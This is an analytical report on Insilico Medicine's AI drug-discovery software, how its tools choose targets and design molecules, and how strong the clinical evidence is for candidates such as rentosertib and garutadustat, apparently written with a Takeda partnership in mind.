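| Choose a target | PandaOmics | Gene activity, genetic evidence and text about a disease | A ranked list of targets |
| Design molecules | Generative Chemistry | The shape of the binding site, or molecules known to bind there | New structures with scores |
| Predict their behaviour in the body | ADMET Profiling, Golden Cubes | Molecular structures | Predicted properties and side targets |
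| Estimate binding | Alchemistry, MDFlow | A short list of molecules and the protein's structure | Estimated binding strength |
| Plan the synthesis | Retrosynthesis | One molecular structure | A route from simpler chemicals |
| Make and test | Laboratories | The chosen molecules | Measurements for the next round |

Real programmes are less tidy. Chemists go through everything below the first row many times, ideally with better molecules each time.

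### Choosing a target

Insilico has been developing PandaOmics since 2014. A researcher picks a disease, and the program looks for genes that behave differently in patients than in healthy people. It combines those differences with genetic evidence and text such as research papers, then ranks the genes by how closely they seem linked to the disease. Users can add their own criteria. For example, one large drug company wanted proteins that nobody had tried as targets in a clinical study, that a small molecule or antibody could act on, and that carried a limited risk of toxicity.

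In the first half of 2026, Insilico Medicine moved PandaOmics from whole-tissue samples to single cells, with more than 1,400 datasets covering over 100 diseases. Whole-tissue measurements average over many types of cell, which can hide a change in a rare type, while single-cell data show which cells have changed.

A high rank is a reason to do experiments, but it doesn't prove that the target causes the disease. A gene may be more active in patients because their bodies are responding to the illness. Text is also biased, since scientists publish most about already popular genes. So Insilico bred mice to check Target Z before investing in the chemistry.

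Medicine42 could also influence the choice of target, because its one application, inClinico, predicts whether a drug will get through Phase 2, where a bad target usually becomes apparent. Insilico trained inClinico on trial results from before 2021 and tested it on trials that reported in the first nine months of 2021. Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, it scored the successful one higher 86% of the time. A drug company also asked for predictions of seven outcomes from its own Phase 2 trials, and inClinico got five right. Coin tosses would get at least five right 23% of the time, so the second test is weak evidence.

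### Generating molecules

Chemists traditionally find a molecule for a target by screening a library, which means testing a large collection of existing molecules and keeping the few that work. Even a billion molecules would be a tiny sample of the possible drug-sized molecules, whose number is commonly estimated at a 1 followed by 60 zeros. In generative chemistry, a model instead proposes structures that may never have existed, and a scoring program steers it towards useful ones.

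Chemistry42 can work from the shape of the binding site, the pocket on the protein where the drug should fit. On the August earnings call (Insilico Medicine), Zhavoronkov said the company seldom uses predicted protein structures and prefers "real crystals", meaning structures measured by crystallography. He said predicting protein structures, the task Google's AlphaFold is known for, makes up only 1% to 2% of small-molecule drug discovery.

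The other starting point is a set of molecules that already bind to the target. The software looks for new structures that share their important features. Well-known targets often have both crystal structures and published molecules. Takeda's programmes would be easier if they involve such targets, but there would also be more patents to avoid. In a product update, Insilico Medicine described a tool that extracts chemical structures and test results from patents, which would help with finding known molecules and avoiding patented ones.

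Ivanenkov, Polykovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Chemistry42*, describe the software as a combination of AI with established methods from computational and medicinal chemistry. Researchers have developed several kinds of generative model for such systems:

- Language models treat a molecule as text. In the widely used SMILES notation, ethanol is CCO: two carbon atoms and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left out. A model trained on millions of these strings can write new ones, much as a chatbot writes sentences.
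- Autoencoders compress a molecule into a list of numbers and rebuild it from the list. Small changes to the numbers produce related molecules.
- Generative adversarial networks consist of two models trained against each other. One produces molecules, and the other tries to tell them apart from real ones.
- Genetic algorithms keep the best molecules in a group, swap or alter pieces of them, and repeat.
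- Three-dimensional models place atoms directly inside the binding pocket.

Without further guidance, these models produce plausible molecules unrelated to the target. Chemistry42 therefore passes each new structure to a reward module, which scores it on properties such as how well it is predicted to bind to the target. The generator uses these scores to shift gradually towards higher-scoring structures, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

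#### A small example of a score

A useful drug has to do well on several measures at once, so the reward combines them. In an invented example, a chemist gives potency 40% of the weight, ADMET (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity) 30%, ease of synthesis 20% and novelty 10%. Each property gets a score between 0 and 1.

| | Molecule A | Molecule B | Molecule C |
|---|---|---|---|
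| Potency (40%) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| ADMET (30%) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ease of synthesis (20%) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Novelty (10%) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weighted average | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Molecule A has the best average even though it is almost impossible to make. The geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results instead of adding them. For B, that is 0.75^0.4 × 0.70^0.3 × 0.80^0.2 × 0.60^0.1, or 0.73. One very low score greatly reduces the product, so A falls to last place and B, which has no serious weakness, comes first.

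The weights matter as much as the formula. A chemist working on a target that many companies are pursuing might raise the weight on novelty, because competitors have probably patented the obvious structures.

#### Why a high score can be misleading

The score is a prediction, and a generator can find molecules for which the prediction is badly wrong. Chemists measure potency by the IC50, the concentration of a drug that halves the target's activity, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 molecules that all have a mediocre IC50 of 1,000 nanomolar, and the scoring model is typically wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the molecule with the best score will seem about 500 times more potent than it is. Its predicted IC50 would be about 2 nanomolar, which would be excellent for a drug.

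Training on the score makes this worse, because the generator also learns to exploit any systematic flaw in it, a problem AI researchers call reward hacking. Docking programs, for instance, estimate how well a molecule fits into a pocket, and many give large molecules better scores because these touch more of the protein. A generator trained only on docking scores can drift towards big, greasy molecules that barely dissolve.

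Chemists can reduce the problem by combining scoring methods that have different weaknesses, and by rejecting molecules too unlike the ones the scoring model was trained on. In 2026, Insilico added confidence and uncertainty indicators to all its property models, which should help chemists spot unreliable predictions. But chemists still have to make a molecule and test it to be sure of its potency.

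### Narrowing the list

ADMET models predict from a molecule's structure whether it will dissolve, how fast the liver will break it down and whether it is likely to be toxic. Chemists can use them to filter molecules after generation or include them in the reward, as in the example above. Golden Cubes predicts which kinases a molecule might block by accident. Kinases are a family of more than 500 enzymes with similar binding sites.

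These models are least reliable for unfamiliar kinds of molecule, which are what generators are meant to produce. Small error rates also add up. If a molecule has to meet ten requirements and each prediction is right 90% of the time, all ten predictions will be right for only about 35% of molecules, assuming the errors are independent.

Newer models are not always better. Nach01, Insilico's general model for chemistry and biology, with a billion parameters, was the company's best model for 65% of the ADMET properties after extra training on ADMET data, according to the draft listing document. Zhavoronkov said on the call that a simple algorithm with three or four inputs sometimes beats everything else.

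#### Estimating how tightly a molecule binds

Alchemistry uses physics to compare two similar molecules. In the usual form of this method, a computer simulation gradually turns molecule A into molecule B, once inside the protein's pocket and once in water. The difference between the two energy changes shows which molecule binds more tightly:

ΔΔG = ΔG(A to B in the protein) − ΔG(A to B in water)

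A negative result means B binds more tightly. At room temperature, about 1.4 kilocalories per mole corresponds to a tenfold difference in binding strength. Good calculations are often off by about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or a factor of five. That is accurate enough to decide which of several dozen molecules to make first, but not to choose between two that are nearly equal. The method works best when A and B share most of their atoms, so it is more useful for improving a lead than for finding the first hit.

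MDFlow runs molecular dynamics simulations, which track how atoms move. They can show, for example, whether a molecule soon drifts out of the pocket. Both tools need a good model of the protein, which is harder to build when the binding site contains metal atoms. Insilico's 2026 update to MDFlow included a more realistic treatment of zinc.

#### Planning the synthesis

Chemists must also be able to make the proposed molecule. Retrosynthesis software works backwards from the finished molecule, splitting it into simpler pieces until it reaches chemicals that a laboratory can buy. Insilico claimed in the draft listing document that a version of Nach01 trained for this task predicted the correct route for 95% of molecules, but did not define "correct". Tests of this kind often compare a model's answer with a published route, which a newly invented molecule doesn't have. A reaction that looks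 plausible can also produce very little of the intended product in the laboratory.

### Making and testing the molecules

Chemists choose a small share of the generated structures to make. Zhavoronkov said that Insilico still needs "a human in the loop to some extent", partly because medicinal chemists won't make something that doesn't look like a drug to them. Their reluctance probably helps guard against reward hacking, but it may also lead them to reject good molecules that look strange.

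Insilico opened an automated laboratory in Suzhou, Life Star 1, in December 2022. The equipment Insilico lists includes DNA sequencers, cell incubators, imaging systems and vehicles that carry samples. Most of this equipment is for biology, so the laboratory is better suited to testing targets and molecules than to making molecules.

The team then feeds test results back into the software. If a group of molecules is less potent than predicted, the team can retrain the scoring model on the new data before generating more. Changes to the molecules also become smaller as a programme goes on. Insilico Medicine's product page, *Design and optimize small molecules with Generative AI and Physics-based methods*, lists "scaffold hopping", which replaces the core of a molecule, and "R-group exploration", which keeps the core and changes the groups attached to it.

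This cycle can only run as fast as laboratories can make and test the molecules. Zhavoronkov said that AI companies without a presence in China, or laboratories that can validate results quickly, "will not be able to catch up soon". He was describing an advantage for Insilico, but if he is right, some of the company's speed comes from fast laboratories and not from AI.

### Garutadustat, a drug for a known target

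Garutadustat (ISM5411), Insilico's candidate for inflammatory bowel disease, shows how these steps work with a known target, which Insilico didn't need AI to discover. It blocks prolyl hydroxylases (PHDs), enzymes that mark proteins called HIFs for destruction. When a drug blocks the enzymes, HIFs build up and switch on genes that help repair the gut lining. The review *Hypoxia inducible factor prolyl hydroxylases in inflammatory bowel disease* cites two 2008 studies in which PHD inhibitors protected mice with colitis.

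#### Setting the requirements

Insilico Medicine wanted a pill that would block the enzymes in the gut with little of it reaching the blood, because HIFs also affect the production of red blood cells and the growth of blood vessels. The company's *PHD1/2* lists cancer, blood clots and high blood pressure among the possible risks of exposing the whole body to a PHD inhibitor.

Most oral drugs have to pass into the blood, and an ordinary ADMET score is higher for molecules that do so easily. Using that score to design a drug that has to stay out of the blood would steer a generator towards the wrong molecules, so someone had to recognise this and set different requirements.

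Chemistry42 can search for a selective molecule, but the biologists also had to decide which of the enzyme's three versions to block, and the evidence was mixed. In *Dynamics of Prolyl Hydroxylases Levels During Disease Progression in Experimental Colitis*, levels of PHD1 and PHD2 rose as mice developed colitis, while PHD3 stayed the same. The paper argues for sparing PHD3 because the gut needs it to function normally. But *Local Stabilization of Hypoxia-Inducible Factor-1α Controls Intestinal Inflammation* cites evidence that a defect in PHD3 helps protect the gut barrier in mice. Insilico chose to block PHD1 and PHD2.

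#### What the programme produced

According to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development, Chemistry42 designed molecules from the structure of the PHD protein, and Insilico's researchers then improved them. When Insilico announced the results, it said about 115 compounds had been made and tested. The programme had produced two preclinical candidates in 12 months, one for bowel disease and one for anaemia, so the 115 may include compounds for both.

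BiopharmaTrend's *Breaking Barriers in Inflammatory Bowel Disease Treatment Using Generative AI* gives the main measurements from the scientific paper, in which garutadustat appears as ISM012-042. Its IC50 was 1.9 nanomolar for PHD1 and 2.5 nanomolar for PHD2. It had little effect on PHD3 and stayed mainly in the colon. The molecule therefore met the team's main requirements.

It is less certain whether they were the right requirements. Gossamer Bio stopped developing GB004, an earlier PHD inhibitor, for ulcerative colitis after it missed its efficacy goals in Phase 2. BiopharmaTrend blames the failure on the problems of exposing the whole body to such a drug. But *Local Stabilization of Hypoxia-Inducible Factor-1α Controls Intestinal Inflammation* describes the same compound, under its earlier name AKB-4924, as having reduced effects outside the gut when given by mouth. Perhaps GB004 was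 too weak or didn't block the right enzymes for long enough. Or blocking PHDs may not help patients much, in which case garutadustat will fail too, however well Insilico designed it.

Takeda would face the same risk with any target it supplies.

#### ISM0676, a second example

ISM0676, the obesity candidate that took 14 months and fewer than 200 molecules, also has a known target. It blocks GIPR, a receptor for a hormone that the gut releases after meals. Eli Lilly's obesity drug tirzepatide activates the same receptor, so the biologists again had to decide whether to block or activate it before the chemists could start. Insilico designed ISM0676 as a pill that patients could take alone or with other drugs.

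Insilico has used its approach on quite different kinds of target, since GIPR sits in the cell membrane and PHDs are enzymes inside the cell. In both programmes, the laboratories made only about 10 to 14 molecules a month on average. If the molecule counts are typical, Insilico saves time by needing fewer molecules rather than by making them unusually fast.

Two successes can't show how much of this was due to the software, because nobody ran the same programmes without it. An experienced team with a well-studied target and good contractors might also have needed relatively few molecules.

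### What changed in 2026

The biggest change to the chemistry tools was a new version of Nach01. Insilico retrained it in the MMAI Gym, a collection of data, exercises and tests for teaching AI models about drug discovery. The training data included 14 million pairs of molecules and a million examples of molecules in their protein surroundings. A model can learn from the pairs how a small structural change affects a molecule's properties.

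The new version, Nach01 MMAI, can alter a molecule in three dimensions in response to a written request, such as one to improve solubility without losing an important contact with the protein. In its half-year report, Insilico Medicine claims a fivefold improvement over earlier models but doesn't say what improved. A model that is five times better at satisfying predicted scores may not produce five times as many good drugs.

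Insilico also launched Chemistry42+ in the second quarter. It lets a chemist describe a task in ordinary language, and an AI agent then runs the necessary programs. The agent can, for example, clean up a dataset or look for "activity cliffs", where a tiny change to a molecule causes a large change in potency. This could save specialists a lot of routine work and let other chemists use tools they would otherwise need help to use. The agent still depends on the underlying models, though, and doesn't make their toxicity predictions any more accurate.

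Chemistry42+ uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to operate other software, so Insilico's customers can also use Chemistry42+ tools from outside products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Insilico is making similar connections for PandaOmics and its protein-design software. Aliper, the company's president, said on the call that Insilico now puts more resources into these newer AI products than into the standard versions of its software.

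Insilico has not disclosed which tools it will use for Takeda or whether outside language models may process Takeda's data. This could be sensitive, since both companies are keeping the targets secret. One option is a small model that runs on a company's own computers. Insilico and the AI company Liquid AI have trained one with 2.6 billion parameters, mainly for planning synthesis.

### Competition from general-purpose AI models

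Insilico is opening its tools to outside models partly because those models could compete with its own. Zhavoronkov said on the call that large models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to be "comparable" to Insilico's in target discovery, though "not at our level". The outside models already do better on some tests. Their strength in target discovery is plausible because much of the work is reading papers and combining public data, which general-purpose models do well.

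In chemistry, he counts more than 700 separate prediction tasks and says large language models often "do not come even close" to Insilico's tools. Insilico has spent 12 years developing its methods and has data from its own programmes, including on molecules that failed and were never published. General-purpose models have been trained on little of this data.

Most of the evidence for that claim comes from Insilico, which designs many of the tests, enters its own models in them and sells training to companies that want better results. Zhavoronkov admitted to being "a little biased". A drug discovery company may well write more realistic tests than an AI company would, but they will tend to cover the tasks it considers important and has practised.

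Some outside evidence suggests that general-purpose models can design molecules. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised models still helped supply the sequences and choose which designs to test.

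This is OpenAI's account of its own models, and it concerns proteins, so it doesn't directly contradict Zhavoronkov. Proteins are chains built from 20 standard amino acids, and cells can make them from a DNA sequence. Small molecules have no comparable standard set of building blocks, and each may need its own synthesis route. A molecule that binds to its target also has to pass the other tests for a PCC. But OpenAI's result weakens any broader claim that general-purpose models can't do molecular design. The result would matter more to Takeda if the collaboration includes peptides or antibodies.

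The title of *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) refers to the problem of choosing a group of experiments and using the results to choose the next group. A chemistry team does this in every round of making and testing compounds. If general-purpose models are good at it, they could take over some of the planning, even while specialised software still makes the predictions.

Insilico's own results also suggest that the gap in chemistry could close quickly. The Liquid AI model improved up to tenfold on some chemistry tasks after training in the MMAI Gym. A larger 24-billion-parameter model improved on 78 drug design tasks and matched or beat several specialised models. Zhavoronkov said the leading general-purpose models could overtake Insilico's on some tasks with enough of the right training. Insilico sells that training, so it may be helping to create competitors.

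He expects the lead to last at least another year and a half, or until early 2028 counting from August 2026. The first Takeda candidate could arrive around then if Insilico keeps to its usual pace. Takeda can therefore benefit from the current software even if general-purpose models catch up soon afterwards. For programmes that start later, Insilico's data, chemists and access to fast laboratories may matter more than its algorithms.

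## What evidence there is that the platform produces working drugs

Insilico has named more than 30 drug candidates, and regulators have allowed 13 of them into human trials. Rentosertib is the only one with published results that bear on whether it helps patients, and those results come from 71 people over 12 weeks.

### How fast Insilico finds candidates

Insilico's claim of 12 to 18 months is based on timelines it released in early 2025. According to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*, the company made an average of about 70 molecules per programme before choosing one. On its website, Insilico gives a range of 60 to 200 and dates the programmes to 2021–2024.

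Insilico Medicine isn't consistent about when it starts timing its programmes or which benchmark it compares them with. In its half-year report, it counts from target discovery and compares itself with a traditional 4.5 years. *AI Meets IPF*, which its researchers published on Springer Nature Communities in mid-2025, counts from project initiation and gives an average of 13 months, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. Drug Target Review put the industry figure at 2.5 to more than four years in July 2026. Depending on the figures used, Insilico saves between one and three and a half years. Zhavoronkov's nine to 18 months is probably the range across programmes, with 13 months as the average.

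The starting point matters because finding and checking a new target can take a long time, and Paul and colleagues' 4.5 years begins only once a company has a target. If Insilico's figure really includes target discovery, the comparison understates the time Insilico saves. But the history of Target Z, its undisclosed pain target, suggests that Insilico sometimes starts counting after it has found the target. On the August call (Insilico Medicine), management dated a key experiment on the target to "almost two years ago" and said the company had known the target for quite a while before that. Insilico named the drug candidate in July 2026, so getting from target to candidate took at least 20 months or so, which is outside the usual range even without the search for the target.

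#### Programmes missing from the average

The benchmark covers only programmes that ended in a candidate, so a programme that Insilico dropped after 20 months has no effect on the average. At Paul's success rates, only about half of programmes get from target to PCC, so 22 candidates would take about 43 attempts. Insilico may do much better than that, but the average time to a candidate doesn't show whether it does. Paul's stage times also describe a programme that gets through, so the comparison of times is fair in this respect, but it leaves out how much work went into the failures.

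Slow programmes that are still running are missing too. Suppose a company starts ten programmes on the same day, and five take 12 months while the other five take 30. After 18 months, the average for finished programmes is 12 months, but it rises to 21 once all ten have finished. This bias is strongest for a company that has recently started many programmes, as Insilico has.

The average is also shorter because most of Insilico's candidates are for known targets, where earlier researchers have done much of the biology. I still think Insilico is fast. The longest time it usually takes, 18 months, is a year less than the shortest time it gives for traditional methods, though this speed comes from its fast Chinese laboratories as well as the AI.

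### How many candidates reach human trials

On the August call, Zhavoronkov counted 33 PCCs, 13 IND approvals, eight Phase 1 trials under way, one Phase 2 programme and one in Phase 3. In *Insilico revenue soars*, an article for the news site Bamboo Works, Wen (2026) also counted ten programmes in human trials. Insilico is running four of these itself, and partners are involved in the other six.

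The 13 approvals are better evidence than the 33 candidates because they depend on a regulator rather than Insilico's judgement. They also make it less likely that Insilico achieves its speed by naming candidates before they are ready, since unready candidates should fail in the IND-enabling studies.

If none has failed at this stage, as Insilico says, the record is impressive, because at Paul's success rate of 69%, the chance of 13 candidates in a row getting through would be less than 1%. But 13 is a small number, and a true failure rate as high as 20% could produce the same run by luck about one time in 18. If Insilico's candidates never failed at this stage and matched Paul's average in later stages, a new PCC would have about a 12% chance of approval instead of 8%.

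Insilico's older candidates give a reason for caution. The company had named 22 by the end of 2024. IND-enabling studies usually take about a year, but by August 2026, at least 19 months later, Insilico had 13 approvals in total, so at least nine of the 22 had none. If all nine were dropouts, the dropout rate would be at least 41%, which is worse than the industry's 31%. Some of the nine may be waiting for money or a partner. Insilico could reasonably say that a shelved candidate hasn't failed, but Takeda would get no medicine from it.

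#### Updates to December 2026

The number of candidates has risen to at least 34. Insilico Medicine's *AI Against Aging Target* (2026), a press release of 4 December, names ISM3167, a pill that activates a receptor called APJ. ISM3167 was not among the nine candidates that Insilico had named in 2026 by August.

A day earlier, the company announced the first human dosing of ISM9528, the drug for Target Z. The headline of Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成ISM9528首次人体临床给药* (2026) calls the study exploratory and says that the founder and chief executive, Zhavoronkov, took part as a healthy volunteer. In August, Feng Ren had hoped to submit an IND application for the drug in the second quarter of 2027, so this study seems to have come before the usual application. Zhavoronkov's participation shows that he has confidence in the drug, but the study can't show that it relieves pain in patients.

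### Rentosertib's first trial in patients

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), the disease rentosertib is meant to treat, affects about 5 million people worldwide. Patients survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the trial. The three approved drugs, nintedanib, pirfenidone and nerandomilast, slow the disease, but patients keep getting worse, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

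Rentosertib's target, TNIK, is involved in several signalling pathways that contribute to scarring. *Most Promising Emerging Therapies for Pulmonary Fibrosis* links it to cell growth, cell structure and control of the material between cells. In fibrosis, TNIK helps activate fibroblasts, the cells that produce scar tissue. Insilico used AI both to pick the target and to design the molecule, so rentosertib is a test of the whole platform. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from target discovery to a preclinical candidate. It also reports two Phase 1 trials, one in 78 healthy people, in which the drug was safe enough to continue testing.

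#### Design and results

Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reported that the Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 adults at 21 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 18. One group took a placebo, and the others took the drug at 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients could stay on their usual IPF drugs.

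The trial's primary endpoint, the main result it was meant to measure, was safety and tolerability, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. The researchers measured lung capacity, a secondary endpoint, as forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

FVC rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, a difference of about 119 millilitres. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that blood levels of several proteins linked to scarring also fell in the 60-milligram group, which suggests the drug was acting on the disease process. Insilico Medicine called the results, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, the industry's first clinical proof of concept for AI-driven drug discovery.

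Other results were weaker. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* quotes the researchers calling the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive". Coughing improved, but only at 60 milligrams once a day, according to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and well tolerated, with rare side effects including liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

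#### How much 71 patients can show

Breathing test results vary from one visit to the next, and IPF progresses at different speeds in different people. If we assume that the 12-week change in FVC has a standard deviation of 180 millilitres among similar patients, then with 18 patients in one group and 17 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would run from about zero to about 240 millilitres. The drug could then be anything from nearly useless to extremely good.

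The headline result is also the best of three doses. With the same assumed spread, the best of three groups taking a useless drug would still beat the true average by about 36 millilitres, because there were three chances to be lucky. The benefit rose with the dose, which should happen with a working drug and usually doesn't happen by luck. This supports Insilico's case but doesn't settle it, because patients on 30 milligrams twice a day improved less than those on 60 milligrams once a day, even though both groups took the same total amount. The difference may be due to the higher peak blood level from a single large dose, or to chance.

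Twelve weeks is a short trial for this disease. The EU Clinical Trials Register entry for another IPF drug, RXC007, notes the same weakness in a 12-week trial. AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* reports that patients on a placebo in the Phase 3 trial of nerandomilast lost an average of 183.5 millilitres over 52 weeks. At that rate they would lose about 42 millilitres in 12 weeks, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between patients. The rentosertib trial was also far too short to show whether patients live longer.

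The trial provides even less evidence about rare harm. If a serious side effect affects one in 20 patients, there is about a 40% chance that none of the 18 people on the highest dose would have it. Liver problems deserve particular attention because patients would probably take the drug for years.

The trial justified a larger one. There was no obvious major safety problem, the blood tests fitted the theory, and lung capacity moved in the right direction. Ren went further on the August call, saying that most competing drugs only slow the decline in lung function while rentosertib improves it. That comparison is weak because it sets a 12-week result from a very small group against results from larger and often much longer trials. Nerandomilast's benefit at its higher dose was 69 millilitres over a year. Rentosertib may be far better than that, but very large effects in very small trials usually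 shrink when researchers repeat the trials.

Drug developers have had disappointments with IPF before. Bexotegrast also had encouraging results after 12 weeks, with slower loss of lung capacity and less sign of collagen in lung scans. Its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, then began a trial for 1,113 patients, with the main measurement at 52 weeks. The trial's entry on ctis.eu, *A randomized, double-blind, dose-ranging, placebo-controlled study*, shows that it started in July 2024 and ended in April 2025, so no patient can have reached week 52. Another drug, ziritaxestat, reached Phase 3 but did not work.

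### The Phase 3 trial

Drug companies normally run a larger Phase 2b trial after a result like rentosertib's, to confirm the benefit and settle the dose, but Insilico skipped this step. Ren said China's Center for Drug Evaluation allowed this because of the drug's "remarkable efficacy". Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the Phase 3 programme on 7 July and the first dosing of a patient on 9 September.

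Respiratory Therapy describes a randomised, double-blind trial that should enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Patients will take rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks, and the primary endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in FVC. The table compares this trial with the earlier one and trials of two other IPF drugs. The figures for deupirfenidone, a modified version of pirfenidone, come from an earlier Respiratory Therapy report.

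| Trial | Patients | Length | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, Phase 2a | 71 | 12 weeks | China |
| Deupirfenidone, Phase 2b | 257 | 26 weeks | Global |
| Rentosertib, Phase 3 | 320 | 52 weeks | China |
| Nerandomilast, Phase 3 | 1,177 | 52 weeks | 36 countries |

Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial is only slightly larger than the Phase 2b trial of deupirfenidone, but it should be large enough if the drug is as good as it looked in Phase 2a. Assuming two equal groups and a standard deviation of 300 millilitres in the yearly change, a true benefit of 119 millilitres, as seen in Phase 2a, would give a statistically significant result about 94% of the time. The trial could still fail if rentosertib is only as good as nerandomilast, an approved drug, because a benefit of 69 millilitres would lower that chance to about 55%.

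By BIO's count, 58% of drugs that enter Phase 3 get through it. Rentosertib's chance is probably lower, because most of the drugs BIO counted had stronger Phase 2 evidence.

#### When the results will arrive

Ren expects the main results by 2029. That is much more realistic than Wen's estimate that they were unlikely before the end of 2027, though the two don't strictly conflict, since Wen gave an earliest date and Ren a latest. Wen reasoned that a 52-week trial that began in July 2026 would finish around the end of June 2027, but patients start at different times, and the trial has to wait for the last one to finish. The first patient began in September 2026 and won't finish until September 2027. If it takes 18 months to recruit all 320, the last would finish in about March 2029.

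The rentosertib programme began in 2019, according to Wen, so it took about seven years to reach Phase 3. Paul's average times add up to nine and a half years. Rentosertib was therefore still ahead by about two of the three years that Insilico says it saves in discovery, partly because it skipped Phase 2b. Garutadustat was also ahead early on but no longer is.

#### What a good result would leave open

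Zhavoronkov said that rentosertib would be the only drug of its kind if it outperforms standard treatment and changes the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The trial compares it with a placebo, so even a clear success wouldn't directly show that it beats nintedanib or nerandomilast. An expert quoted in Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* expects the older drugs to be hard to displace, despite their side effects, because they will become cheaper as their patents expire.

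All the efficacy data so far come from China, and so will the Phase 3 results. The Phase 2a researchers called for studies of patients "from around the globe", AJMC reported. Insilico had planned a 60-patient Phase 2a trial in the United States, and Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* mentioned a separate American Phase 2b/3 study in 2025. Insilico has since put its American IND for the oral drug on inactive status. The half-year report's only explanation is "changes in our R&D strategies".

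Wen also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once put a temporary hold on a trial of rentosertib, and takes this as a sign of how strictly regulators treat AI-designed molecules. I doubt the hold shows much about AI, because the FDA also puts holds on trials of drugs designed without it. The inactive investigational new drug application (IND) matters more, because it leaves rentosertib with no open route for now to the US, the world's largest drug market. Even if the drug succeeds in China, it would probably need further trials to reach the US market.

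### AI-designed drugs in general

In mid-2025, Insilico's researchers wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. In September 2026, the company called rentosertib's trial the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. If that is right, no such drug can have been approved by the normal route, which requires Phase 3 results. A broader definition of AI design would include drugs made with older computational methods, such as zasocitinib, which Takeda bought from Nimbus.

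The reported success rate of AI drugs depends partly on which drugs are counted. Counts can include molecules that an AI model generated, old drugs that software matched to a new disease, and ordinary drugs for targets that an algorithm picked. AI's role in each is very different, so a single success rate for all of them would be hard to interpret.

Any improvement would also be hard to measure. BIO puts the Phase 2 success rate at 29%. Even if AI raised it to 45%, which would transform the industry, researchers would need results from about 67 Phase 2 programmes to have a good chance of telling the improvement apart from luck. Insilico has finished one. The early benefit that IQVIA reported in 2026 may be real, but much smaller samples can easily give a rate that is too high or too low.

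Better chemistry should improve Phase 1 results first, because a well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic or to disappear from the blood too soon. If a platform improves only the chemistry, its drugs could do very well in Phase 1 and still fail at the usual rate in Phase 2, where the choice of target matters more. Wen similarly argues that faster discovery would be worth much less if it didn't improve success in the long and expensive clinical phase.

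Defenders can answer that speed is valuable even at the same failure rate, since a company can try more drugs in the same time. Zhavoronkov made a broader case to Drug Discovery News, saying that rentosertib already shows AI's potential to shorten timelines, find new targets and produce "compounds with real clinical benefits". I think the claim about timelines is well supported. The claim about targets is reasonable if "find" means proposing a target that passes its first tests. The claim about clinical benefits is premature because only 18 patients were on the best dose.

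### How much of this applies to Takeda

The rentosertib trial tested both the choice of target and the design of the molecule. If Takeda supplies known targets, only the design matters to Takeda. The evidence on design is fairly good. Insilico made a molecule that people could take for 12 weeks and that seems to have affected the disease process, and regulators have let a dozen other candidates into trials.

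Takeda would also learn less from a Phase 3 failure than Insilico's shareholders would. The most likely cause would be that blocking TNIK doesn't help enough, which would be weak evidence about a drug for a different target. A success would be similarly limited as evidence, because much of what it showed would be specific to TNIK. Takeda would learn more from the safety data, since 52 weeks of treatment could reveal slow-developing toxicity that earlier studies were too short to detect.

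TNIK may also have been a fairly easy protein to design for. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* argues that the case supports Insilico's approach for well-characterised targets that hold one main shape a drug can bind to. Insilico calls TNIK a novel target, but the new part was its link to IPF, and chemists can know a protein's structure well long before anyone ties it to a disease. Many of the targets Takeda might nominate would also be well characterised and hold one main shape. Rentosertib is much weaker evidence that the platform can produce drugs for proteins that keep changing shape.

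Rentosertib also does not show that Insilico can make a best-in-class drug, which is what Takeda seems to want. It is first in class, so there is no rival drug with the same target to compare it with. Garutadustat is closer to what Takeda seems to want because its target was already known. Its Phase 2a trial had enrolled 30 patients by August 2026. Another relevant case is Insilico's cancer drug ISM6331, which Ren said compared well with competitors in how the body handles it. He also described a preliminary sign of efficacy but gave no response rates.

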